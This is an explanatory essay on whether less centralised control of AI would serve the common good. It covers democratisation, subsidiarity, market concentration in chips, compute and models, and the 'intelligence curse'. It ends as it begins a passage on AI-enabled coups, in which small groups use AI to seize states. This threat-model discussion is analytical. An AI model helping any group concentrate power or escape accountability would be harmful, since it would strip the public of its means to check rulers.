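# Would Less Centralised AI Better Serve the Common Good?

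## What do centralisation and the common good mean here?

Centralisation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the concentration of control over AI systems among a few people or organisations. Control means the power to decide who may build, use, change or stop a system. A few companies in a few states build the most capable general-purpose models. Some critics want to spread this control, or want societies to use AI more sparingly, because they think this would serve the public better. Their opponents answer that wide distribution makes dangerous uses harder to prevent and mistakes harder to correct. Both sides appeal to the common good, and people use "decentralised" for very different arrangements, so part of the disagreement is over what these terms mean.

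### The layers of control

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. They start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first. During training, a program feeds the model a passage of text, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. For the largest models, developers repeat that step over trillions of words on thousands of specialised chips, then train the model further on examples of good answers. The final weights are saved in a file. To use the model, somebody loads the file onto chips, which compute a reply to each question.

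Every stage gives someone some control over the outcome. The owner of the chips decides who can train models on them. The holder of the data decides what a model can learn from. The team that trains the model determines which languages it handles well and which requests it refuses. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can copy, alter and run the model without asking permission. The operator of a running service can turn a customer away, replace the model overnight, or shut the service down for everyone. The rules that bind all these people and the division of the money are two more layers, outside the engineering.

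Control can be central at one layer and divided at the next. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes the making of BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. More than a thousand volunteers around the world built it over a year, but one start-up (Hugging Face) coordinated them and one government (France) paid. An open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, divides control over the weights but not over the original training. Central control over weights is also fragile, because a file is easy to copy. Meta meant to share its LLaMA model only with researchers it selected case by case, but the weights leaked onto a public file-sharing network about a week after release.

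### Distribution and decentralisation

Decentralisation is the division of control among many independent parties. It differs from distribution, which is the spread of machines, copies or users over many places. A company with data centres on five continents is widely distributed but completely centralised, because one board can change or withdraw the model everywhere.

Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, use counts to express the difference. They want anyone who calls a system decentralised to first name a subject, which is the component in question (data, say, or training), and an anchor, which is the sense in which that component could have a centre (ownership, say, or authority). They then count the instances of the subject, the points in the network that hold them, and the separate centres those points belong to under the chosen anchor. Suppose each of the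 company's five data centres runs twenty copies of its model. With the running model as subject and ownership as anchor, the counts are 100 copies, 5 sites and 1 centre. Only the number of centres bears on centralisation, and it would still be 1 if the company built fifty more sites.

Conversely, control can be divided while the hardware is all in one place, as when cryptocurrency machines with many different owners sit in a single building.

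People mix up the two ideas most often when they discuss federated learning. In this method, each participant trains a model on its own data and sends only the resulting updates to a central server, which merges them. Machine-learning researchers widely call this decentralised because the data never leave their owners. Szeląg and colleagues point out that the communication network is a star with one server in the middle. Both descriptions are partly right, since the data stay with many participants but a single server merges the updates.

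Simply counting centres ignores their relative weight. A hundred independent operators still count as a hundred even when one of them serves nearly all the users. Szeląg and colleagues add measures for comparing systems by degree, but people must still judge which anchor to use. For a debate about the public interest, the most important anchor is surely authority, meaning who can build, use, change or stop the system.

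### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies that want to sound as if they are spreading power usually speak of "democratising" AI, a term that is often left unexplained. One researcher labelled passages about democratisation in papers on language processing and machine learning for *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024). The study found that 59% of the papers did not state how AI would be democratised and 75% did not state why. Because only one person did the labelling, the exact figures may be off, but the omissions are common. Where the papers did give a goal, it was mainly wider access and use.

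Seger and colleagues separate four things that the word can mean.

Democratising use makes AI tools easier for many people to get and operate. This is what Microsoft meant when it promised to take AI out of the ivory tower. Wider use can bring real benefits, such as medical advice for someone who lives far from a doctor, but those benefits don't always reach many people. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using a drug-discovery tool, and someone could use it to find new toxins. A licensed user could instead run the tool under controls, and the resulting medicines could still reach everyone who needs them.

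Democratising development lets more people help design and build AI systems. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended the open release of its model by arguing that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. Wider participation also brings in outside researchers who may find flaws that a company's own staff missed, but it lets in people who want to remove the safeguards too.

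Democratising profits means sharing them more widely, through taxes, philanthropy or advance commitments. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, an AI company would bind itself to give away a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a set share of world economic output, such as 1%. The company could keep the same control over its models.

Democratising governance spreads influence over decisions about whether and how AI should be built, used and shared, and by whom. Seger and colleagues give this meaning precedence. They argue that wider access to AI can help or harm, so its value depends on whether it suits the interests and values of the people it affects. Democratic procedures let a community determine this with some claim to legitimacy. On this view, if such a procedure leads to restricted access, as it has for certain medicines, the restriction is democratic and open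 access would override the community's decision.

This conclusion matters for the dispute over centralisation because it means that a democratic decision can favour a central operator. The argument is weakest on procedure, since no existing body represents everyone whom a widely used model affects. Legislatures have authority only within their borders, and participants in open consultations select themselves. Seger and colleagues put more hope in assemblies chosen by lot to mirror the affected population and then briefed by experts. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) count Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, two exercises in asking the public how AI should behave, as initial steps in this direction. They also propose a scale for judging how democratic such efforts are. Some scale of this kind is needed because a company can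 consult a citizens' panel without giving up any control over the final decision.

### Three readings of the common good

Whether spreading control is desirable depends on what the common good is, and there are at least three serious answers.

One reading is total welfare, which favours the arrangement with the highest sum of how well everyone's life goes. Classical utilitarians count the pleasures and pains of all sentient creatures impartially. This reading suits policy analysis because it lets an analyst weigh cheaper medical care against a small added risk of disaster. It also permits heavy losses for a few if the many gain enough. Many philosophers would not call it a reading of the common good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* uses the term for the facilities that members of a community owe it to one another to maintain, such as courts, parks, clean water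 and civil liberties, together with the interests these serve. The obligation comes from the relationship between citizens, much as parents owe their own children special care that an impartial sum could not explain. Philosophers in this tradition think something has gone wrong in a society whose judges and legislators serve only for the salary, even if the courts run well. The two approaches can still lead to the same conclusion. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wanted citizens to take an active interest in public affairs because he thought this was best for everyone's welfare.

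The reading closest to this tradition identifies the common good with the shared social conditions that let all people and groups flourish. Its best-known statement is in *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), a document of the Second Vatican Council, an assembly of Catholic bishops. *Gaudium et Spes* defines the common good as "the sum of those conditions of social life" that give groups and their members ready access to their own fulfilment. These conditions include food, shelter, education, employment, privacy and appropriate information. Pope Leo XIV took up the definition in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical, or papal teaching letter, about AI. He chose his name with Leo XIII in mind, whose 1891 encyclical responded to the Industrial Revolution (Fortune, 2026). *Magnifica Humanitas* starts from the council's wording and adds that the common good is more than a list of conditions or the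 sum of private benefits, and that people can only produce and protect it together. The usual objection is that this reading is too vague, because people disagree about what flourishing is and somebody has to decide.

A third answer comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, above all from Philip Pettit. Pettit argues that a person is free when nobody holds arbitrary power over them, meaning power to interfere in their choices that they cannot effectively check. A slave whose kindly master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time and the slave would have no recourse. This kind of freedom is a common good in the sense that no one can enjoy it securely alone, since it depends on laws and institutions that protect everybody in the same position.

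The three readings differ on a case in which one company gives the whole world a free and excellent medical adviser but keeps the right to change or withdraw it at will. Total welfare rises, and someone who counts only welfare will care about little else except the odds of a future failure. On the shared-conditions reading, the gain in health is part of the common good, but it also matters whether local clinics decline and whether patients and doctors have any say in how the service develops. On Pettit's reading, the arrangement is objectionable from the first day, however well the company behaves, because the company can change or withdraw the service at will.

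By Pettit's standard, an authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI projects would also have the means to dominate people, as would any local hospital board or private owner of a powerful model. The republican remedy is to make those who hold power answerable through law, appeal and removal from office. Dividing power is one way to do that, but dividing it among many parties who answer to nobody would be no improvement.

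### Subsidiarity

The Catholic account of the common good includes subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the level closest to the people affected that can handle them, and that higher levels should support lower ones without replacing them. In the classic formula, Pope Pius XI wrote in 1931 that it is an injustice to give a "higher association what lesser and subordinate organizations can do", a passage the Vatican (2006) quotes in its Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church. The name comes from *subsidium*, Latin for help, and helping lower levels is as much a part of the principle as not replacing them.

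Under the principle, a task stays with the people affected, or a body close to them, if they can do it. If they cannot, but money, training or legal protection would enable them to, the higher body must provide that support. It may take over the task only where such help falls short and, according to the Vatican, for no longer than is absolutely necessary.

So the principle gives public authority a duty to step in, and does not amount to a preference for small units. The Jesuit Social Research Institute (2013) writes that larger bodies have a responsibility to act when smaller ones cannot or will not cope with a problem. Leo XIV likewise writes that subsidiarity gives the state no excuse to withdraw. *Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Christian-democratic commentary from the Martens Centre, states that the aim is participation, not fragmentation. A town cannot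 stop someone on another continent from misusing a powerful model, so subsidiarity would assign that task to a larger body, perhaps an international one.

The difficulty is deciding who judges whether a lower level can cope. A ministry or company that wants to keep a power is likely to conclude that the lower level is not ready for it. The order of questions at least requires the higher body to prove its case and to show whether it has tried helping first.

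Leo XIV's most original move is to argue that large technology companies, rather than the state, are now the highest level in digital life. They hold the expertise and the data, and they set the terms on which people gain access, become visible and earn a living. Older teaching on subsidiarity was mostly about the state, although the Vatican's compendium also lists monopolies among the things that undermine the principle. In Leo XIV's account, the companies therefore have the duties of a higher level. They should not impose their systems from above, and they owe the public independent checks, openness about algorithms, fair access to data and some means of recourse. Tapia and Welikala apply this point to constitutional law in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good*, arguing that a constitution that constrains only the state may leave untouched the private systems that increasingly govern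 daily life.

A fair objection is that companies cannot jail or tax anyone, customers can leave, and a state can break a company up. Leo XIV also calls on states and transnational institutions to set fair rules for these companies, which would make little sense if the companies stood above the states in law. His claim is better read as one about effective power. Whether it is true in a given case then depends on how easily a user can switch to another supplier and how willing a government is to enforce its rules.

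Catholic teaching has long held that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone and that private property is subordinate to this purpose. In the encyclical, Leo XIV extends this teaching to patents, algorithms, platforms and data. He also asks that responsibility be clear at every stage, so that people can identify who must justify a decision, and can challenge it and obtain a remedy. In his view, slower adoption can be part of responsible care, and aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose the values. He calls the whole programme "disarming" AI, by which he means freeing it from the race for dominance and from monopoly control, not rejecting it.

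Readers who do not share the faith can still accept some of this argument. Leo XIV rests human dignity on creation by God, so a secular reader would need another foundation for it, such as human rights. The case for subsidiarity relies more on claims that anyone can test against experience: that people close to a problem know things distant officials do not, and that communities lose the capacity to govern themselves if others always decide for them. In some places these claims will turn out false. Non-Catholics have used this reasoning before. The computer scientist Walter Scheirer recalls in the National Catholic Reporter that Franklin Roosevelt, an Episcopalian, quoted the 1931 encyclical against concentrated economic power while running for president in 1932.

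### Five tests

The three readings and the principle of subsidiarity yield five tests for any arrangement of control over AI.

1. Protection from catastrophe. Does the arrangement keep the risk of mass harm low, whether from misuse, accident or loss of control? Every reading needs this one, since the dead have neither welfare nor freedom.
2. Freedom from domination. Can the people subject to the system check those who run it? This is Pettit's concern, and Leo XIV's when he objects that a few people would settle the morality of machines for everybody else.
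3. Fair access to benefits. Who gets to use the system, and who receives the money? Welfare gives one reason to care and the universal purpose of goods another.
4. Fit with local needs. Does the system work for this language, this clinic, this school, and can the people there adapt it? Scheirer's example is a parent who switches off a chatbot's ability to do a child's homework.
5. Ability to correct mistakes. When something goes wrong, can somebody notice, object, repair the fault and, if necessary, stop the system?

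The last test covers two powers of correction, and an arrangement that strengthens one often weakens the other. A central operator can repair a fault for every user at once, while a user who controls a local copy can refuse a bad change or fix a fault that the operator does not care about. People will probably also disagree about how to rank the tests. Someone who maximises welfare might accept some domination in exchange for a large gain in health, but a follower of Pettit would not regard the gain as compensation.

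### A health service chooses

A hypothetical regional health service wants help sorting referrals and drafting letters to patients. It has four options. It can buy a closed commercial service, a form of structured access in which the operator keeps the weights and sets the conditions of use. It can run an open-weight model on its own machines. It can train a model jointly with other regions by federated learning. Or it can go without AI and spend the money on staff. The table shows who would control each layer under each option.

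| Layer | Closed service | Open-weight model | Jointly trained model | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Vendor | Region | Each region, plus a central server | None needed |
| Patient data | Pass through the vendor's systems | Stay in the region | Stay in each region | Stay in the region |
| Training | Vendor | Original developer; region can adapt the model | Regions together | None |
| Weights | Vendor | Region has its own copy | Each region has a copy | None |
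| Running the model | Vendor | Region | Each region | None |
| Rules of use | Vendor's terms, the contract and the law | Region, within the licence and the law | A joint board, within the law | Region's existing rules |
| Financial gain | Mostly the vendor | Region's savings, less hardware and staff | Shared among the regions, less costs | No AI profits or savings |

The closed service lets more people use AI but decentralises almost nothing else. This may still be worthwhile, because the vendor can repair a dangerous fault for all its customers at once and a small region gets a model it could never have built. The region's power over the vendor depends entirely on its contract and its chances of finding another supplier.

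The open-weight model gives the region control over the weights and over how the model is run, though training remains as centralised as before. The region's engineers can adapt the model to local forms and minority languages, freeze a version that works, and shut it down themselves. They also have to find the faults themselves, because the original developer cannot recall a copy on someone else's machines.

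Joint training is the only one of the four that divides the original development. It also divides control over the data and, if the regions share a governing board, the rule-making. The merging still happens on one server, so whoever runs it holds a good deal of power unless the board controls it. A group of regional health services would probably produce a modest specialised model, which may be enough for letters and referrals.

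Going without AI prevents the vendor from controlling this one service, but the wider industry stays as concentrated as before. Patients on the waiting list avoid new kinds of error but lose any benefit the software would have brought them. Going without AI also does not guarantee local control, since a distant ministry can dictate how clerks sort paper referrals.

Under subsidiarity, the region would make the decision if it had the competence, and the national government would have to lend it engineers if it did not. The region could pass the decision to an assembly of patients and staff drawn by lot, who might well choose the closed service after hearing the evidence. Governance would then be democratic, even though one company would control nearly every technical layer.

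## How centralised is AI today, and why?

The health service could find another supplier much more easily at some layers than at others. At least four developers sell models of similar ability. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and one company designs most of the chips.

### Chips

Nvidia, an American company, held about 70% of the AI chip market in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). It sold $107.6 billion worth of data-centre products in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). More than half of that, $60.1 billion, came from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75%, so its products cost it about a quarter of what customers paid.

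Nvidia's largest customers would like to depend on it less. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are paying for chips designed around their own workloads. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that shipments of custom chips would grow by about 45% in 2026, compared with 16% for the general-purpose chips that Nvidia sells. But designing their own chips does not give these companies independent sources of supply, because one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes chips for all the hyperscalers.

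China has part of a second supply chain. Chinese firms had nearly 41% of the country's AI accelerator market in 2025, and Huawei shipped about half of their cards. Nvidia still had 55%, according to market research described in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

### Data centres

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute (the computing power available for AI) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Google's own chips provide the equivalent of almost 4 million of these. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total. That figure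 excludes smuggled chips and any compute they rent abroad, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap.

The largest AI data centres belong to the same small group of companies. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene about 824. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

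Power is only a rough measure of computing capacity. Colossus 2 is the largest data centre by capacity, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI calculates that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Few organisations can pay for this. Epoch AI (2026) projects that Colossus 2 will have cost about $58 billion when finished. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) projects that world spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world output. The hyperscalers increased their capital spending by about 70% in 2025 and have told investors to expect similar growth in 2026. These investments now absorb most of their operating profits.

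The biggest users of compute don't always own it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates, more cautiously than usual, that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and jobs such as choosing which posts people see on social media.

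That spare capacity may not last. In an illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

### Developers and their customers

Control over the models is less concentrated. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, the best models from four American companies, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, scored between 155 and 159. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order among the top four is unreliable, and even the gap between them and Moonshot is uncertain. Newer models have been released since.

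Hundreds of millions of people use these developers' services. Companies use the models directly or through the hyperscalers' clouds. Their demand has grown especially fast in 2026 for writing software and for agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Customers have switched AI providers quickly before. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI's models took 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, counting sales by both OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. By November 2024, sixteen developers had surpassed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. But the amount required has kept growing. In 2026, xAI agreed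 to rent all of its first Colossus data centre and part of the second to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

### Why size pays

A developer pays for training once, before it has a single customer, and then pays a smaller amount each time someone uses the model. In simplified form:

average cost = F/q + c

Here F is the fixed cost of training, q is the number of units sold, and c is the cost of running each unit, such as a month of service for one customer. The table sets F at $1 billion and compares a low running cost with a high one.

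| Units sold | Training cost per unit | Average cost if c = $1 | Average cost if c = $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $10 | $11 | $30 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $2 | $21 |

With the low running cost, the smaller firm has to charge $11 to break even, while the larger one can charge $3 and still make a profit of $1 billion. The larger firm's advantage is much weaker when running costs are high, because each new customer then adds a lot to a firm's costs. An agent that works for hours needs far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question, so the spread of agents may reduce this advantage of size.

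Korinek and Vipra add that one general model can edit text, check computer code and give health advice, so its developer can spread the fixed cost of training over many industries. Adapting the model to each use adds a further fixed cost, but a much smaller one.

The same arithmetic limits how many developers a market can support. Suppose that, over the life of a model, customers buy 1 billion units at $5 each and each unit costs $1 to run. The remaining $4 billion can pay for four models that cost $1 billion each to train. If training costs rise to $2 billion, it can pay for only two. If sales also double, there is room for four again. Korinek and Vipra see both changes happening. Spending on compute for training frontier models had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years, which pushes the industry towards natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several.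 But the market is growing too, and they do not claim to know whether it will grow faster than training costs.

Fierce competition among AI firms today is weak evidence that the market will stay competitive. When rival products are nearly interchangeable, firms undercut each other until prices are close to running costs, and at those prices no firm recovers its fixed costs. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that prices barely covered running costs. They noted that many digital platforms also lost money for years before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

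AI showed some early signs of consolidation. In 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, alongside a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with other start-ups. Two years later no single developer had won the market, as the close scores at the top show. Korinek and Vipra also point out that AI lacks one of the forces that helped the big platforms grow, because people gain little from others joining the same chatbot, whereas a social network is useless without other users.

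### Owning several layers at once

A firm is vertically integrated when it controls several stages of production. Google is the fullest example, since it designs chips, owns data centres, trains models, and puts them into products such as its search engine and Gmail. Integration can be good for customers, because separate suppliers would each add their own profit margin, and because one firm can fit the parts together better. But it also lets a firm deny rivals something they need, or charge them more for it.

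Korinek and Vipra worried in 2024 that Microsoft could cripple OpenAI, since it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and was developing competing models. OpenAI has since signed with Google and Amazon too, which reduces that danger, but these suppliers also train their own models. Anthropic likewise rents compute from Google while competing with Google's Gemini.

Chip designers can also expand into model distribution. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the start-up that coordinated BLOOM and runs a widely used site for sharing open-weight models. Nvidia's stated aim is to make AI more open and accessible, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026), a Turkish report. If the purchase goes through, the leading chip designer will own a main distribution channel for the models that are supposed to reduce the big firms' control.

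Data gives integrated firms another advantage. Google and Meta train on material from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and xAI trains on posts from X. Owners of such data increasingly block other developers' software from collecting it. In one survey that Korinek and Vipra cite, 79% of American news sites also blocked OpenAI's collection software. Privacy law can add to the imbalance by restricting data transfers between firms, which companies that already hold the data don't need.

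This advantage has limits. Extra data may help a firm less as it accumulates more, in which case a smaller rival gains more from each new user than the leader does. Developers can also rely less on platform owners by generating artificial training data, but this takes more compute and so makes them rely more on chip owners.

### What pulls the other way

Existing AI capabilities get cheaper very quickly. Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text with its GPT-4 models by 92% while improving the answers, so the cost of a given quality of answer fell even further. But the inputs to AI do not always get cheaper. Epoch AI notes that AI chip rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026 because supply was tight.

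Better training methods have also cut the cost of catching up. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model of December 2025, took about a fifth as much computing to train as the original GPT-4, yet it scored 146 against GPT-4's 126. Part of the saving may come from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which somebody must first have paid to develop. The richest developers can also apply better methods to far more compute, so F can rise for new models even as it falls for models that match last year's.

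Open-weight models bring these savings to people who could never train a model themselves. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. One can measure such a lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Both scored 51, while the best closed model by then scored 60.

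The four-month estimate of open models' lag may be too low, because developers know the public tests and can prepare for them, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the extra gap may be an artefact, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may run them badly. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-built furniture.

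### When four months is a long time

A clinic that uses AI to draft letters loses very little if its model is four months behind the newest. The lag matters much more if the newest capability gives its holder a lasting advantage. A sudden gain in the ability to break into computer networks might do so, because four months could be enough to use it before anyone else has a comparable defence.

AI research itself may be such a case. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. Suppose the leader can do in three months what takes its rival four. In a year it does sixteen months' worth of the rival's work, so a four-month lead grows to eight. The lead grows this way only if further progress does not become harder too quickly. The lag Epoch measures has gone from three months to four, too small a change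 to show that the loop is already at work. But a lag measured from public releases leaves out whatever a leading developer uses internally or offers only to selected customers.

### What open weights leave in place

Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware. One of Alibaba's open models from July 2025 has 235 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 235 gigabytes. A standard H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least three are needed just to hold the weights, and running the model takes additional memory. A hospital group could afford that, but renting makes more sense for most people.

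The hyperscalers rent out open-weight models through their clouds alongside closed ones, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes. A customer who uses an open-weight model this way still depends on the cloud company for the machines and the price, but can move the same model to a different host if the relationship goes bad. This option protects the customer against the model's developer. It offers less protection against the owners of compute, since five of them hold most of the supply.

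Users also depend on developers to keep publishing models. Korinek and Vipra attribute Meta's decision to give away its Llama models partly to its advertising business and partly to its late start, because a model below the frontier could attract attention only if it was free. Both reasons can stop applying. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, was close to the frontier and is available only as a service. Existing copies of Llama will keep working, but nobody can force a developer to publish its next model.

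### ITIF's reply to the Vatican

Leo XIV's encyclical speaks of new monopolies in AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, disputed this within days. ITIF's *The Vatican’s “AI Monopolies” Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* argues that it is hard to find a monopoly in the competition-law sense at any layer. It adds that concentration partly reflects economies of scale and the need to recover large research costs, and that size is not a fault in itself.

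ITIF's argument is well supported for models. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek as entrants that have thrived without the private data of Google or Meta, and the test scores show that several developers compete closely. But OpenAI and Anthropic are less independent than this suggests, because they rely on data centres owned largely by Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have also invested in at least one of them. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic may therefore still be indirectly paying some of the same data centre owners.

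ITIF lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle as competitors in cloud services. Competition exists, since OpenAI has been able to add new suppliers, but including IBM makes the field look wider than it is. Five firms own 71% of the compute, and their share has been rising. "Oligopoly", meaning a market with a few large sellers, describes this more accurately than "monopoly" or "robust competition".

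ITIF's case is weakest for chips. It says Amazon and the chip designer AMD are poised to compete with Nvidia. Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia’s AI Chip Supremacy* confirms that Amazon and Google have become Nvidia's toughest competitors and that Anthropic uses chips from both. But Nvidia still has about 70% of the market and a gross margin that few companies facing strong rivals could hold. Its strongest challengers are also two of the biggest owners of data centres, so their success would weaken Nvidia but also extend their own reach across the layers. ITIF does not discuss chip manufacturing, for which all the hyperscalers rely on TSMC.

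ITIF is right that economies of scale explain part of the concentration, as the cost formula shows. Breaking up a developer could mean paying for the same training several times. But a firm can be large for good reasons and still have the power to overcharge its customers or cut them off. Governments regulate electricity companies for this reason, and Korinek and Vipra suggest that rules against unfair discrimination between customers, borrowed from electricity regulation, may one day suit AI.

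The two sides are also partly talking about different things. ITIF asks whether any single firm dominates a market. Leo XIV is concerned with whether people have any say over the companies that shape their daily lives, and people may have very little say even where five such companies compete.

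## What is the danger of a few people controlling powerful AI?

A dominant AI company can overcharge its customers or cut them off, but it still needs staff to run the business and a government that lets it operate. The government in turn needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Some critics of concentrated control fear that AI could remove these needs, and that powerful people would then lose their main reason to treat everyone else well.

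Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, set out this argument at length. Dean Ball (2026) makes a similar case in *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay that opened a blog for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but gives only his own views. The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them, including soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers.
2. People who can withhold their cooperation can bargain for rights, wages and public services.
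3. AI could do the work of most of these people.
4. Whoever controls that AI could therefore stop bargaining.

No country can yet run its army, tax offices and economy this way, so the argument is about where the technology may lead.

### Why rulers have had to bargain

A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd has to find people willing to shoot. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A state also needs people to earn money it can tax, and it struggles to collect if most of them refuse to pay. Ball cites the philosopher David Hume, who observed that rulers have only opinion to support them.

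Drago and Laine give two reasons why powerful organisations look after ordinary people. People bring in money, as taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that lives on taxes gains from good schools, roads and honest courts because these make its citizens more productive. Employers respond to the same incentive, and Silicon Valley companies did their engineers' laundry because the engineers might otherwise have left for a rival.

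Technology has shifted this balance before. Drago and Laine give an example from McInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small warrior elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population. Mass infantry replaced the elite, power spread, and economic inequality fell.

A state that lives on oil revenue has less need for productive citizens, and resource-rich countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Economists call this the resource curse, and Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after it. But the outcomes vary widely. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor autocracies in the early 1970s, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between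 1995 and 2014. By 2010, child deaths in Oman had fallen from 159 per thousand births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil money, they had fallen only from 263 to 109.

A ruler who doesn't need to tax people can neglect them, but won't always do so. Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt, which give people another form of leverage. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken this leverage too, because a government could use AI to spot plotters early and autonomous drones to put down an armed uprising.

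### How AI could replace cooperation

Ball describes how autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, software could replace officials, and the output of data centres could replace the revenue that now comes from human labour. An oil state has made only part of this change, since it still needs people to pump the oil, guard the wells and run the ministries. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving.

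Drago and Laine expect AI to replace company staff from the bottom up. Firms would first hire fewer juniors, then lay off the juniors they have, then do without most managers. In the final stage, which Drago and Laine call their most speculative, some boards would replace even the chief executive.

They also suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022, taxes on all companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like those of oil, governments would have much less financial reason to care whether their citizens prosper.

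AI could free a ruler from much of the leverage people hold over them without replacing everyone the ruler depends on. Suppose holding a country by force takes 100,000 soldiers. The ruler has to recruit from many regions and classes, and some soldiers given a brutal order will have relatives in the crowd. If AI cuts the number to 2,000 technicians, the ruler can choose each one for loyalty and pay them lavishly. The technicians would gain leverage over the ruler while everyone else lost it.

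This step is weakest where it concerns physical work. Drones need spare parts, data centres need electricity, and both need chips that few factories can make. As long as people do this work, they can refuse to do it, and a foreign supplier can halt deliveries. Drago and Laine themselves expect robots to arrive later than AI that can do office work. Soldiers and factory workers may therefore keep their leverage longer than clerks and analysts.

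### Three ways to seize power with AI

Gradual loss of leverage would make a coup easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a small group could use AI to take over a state.

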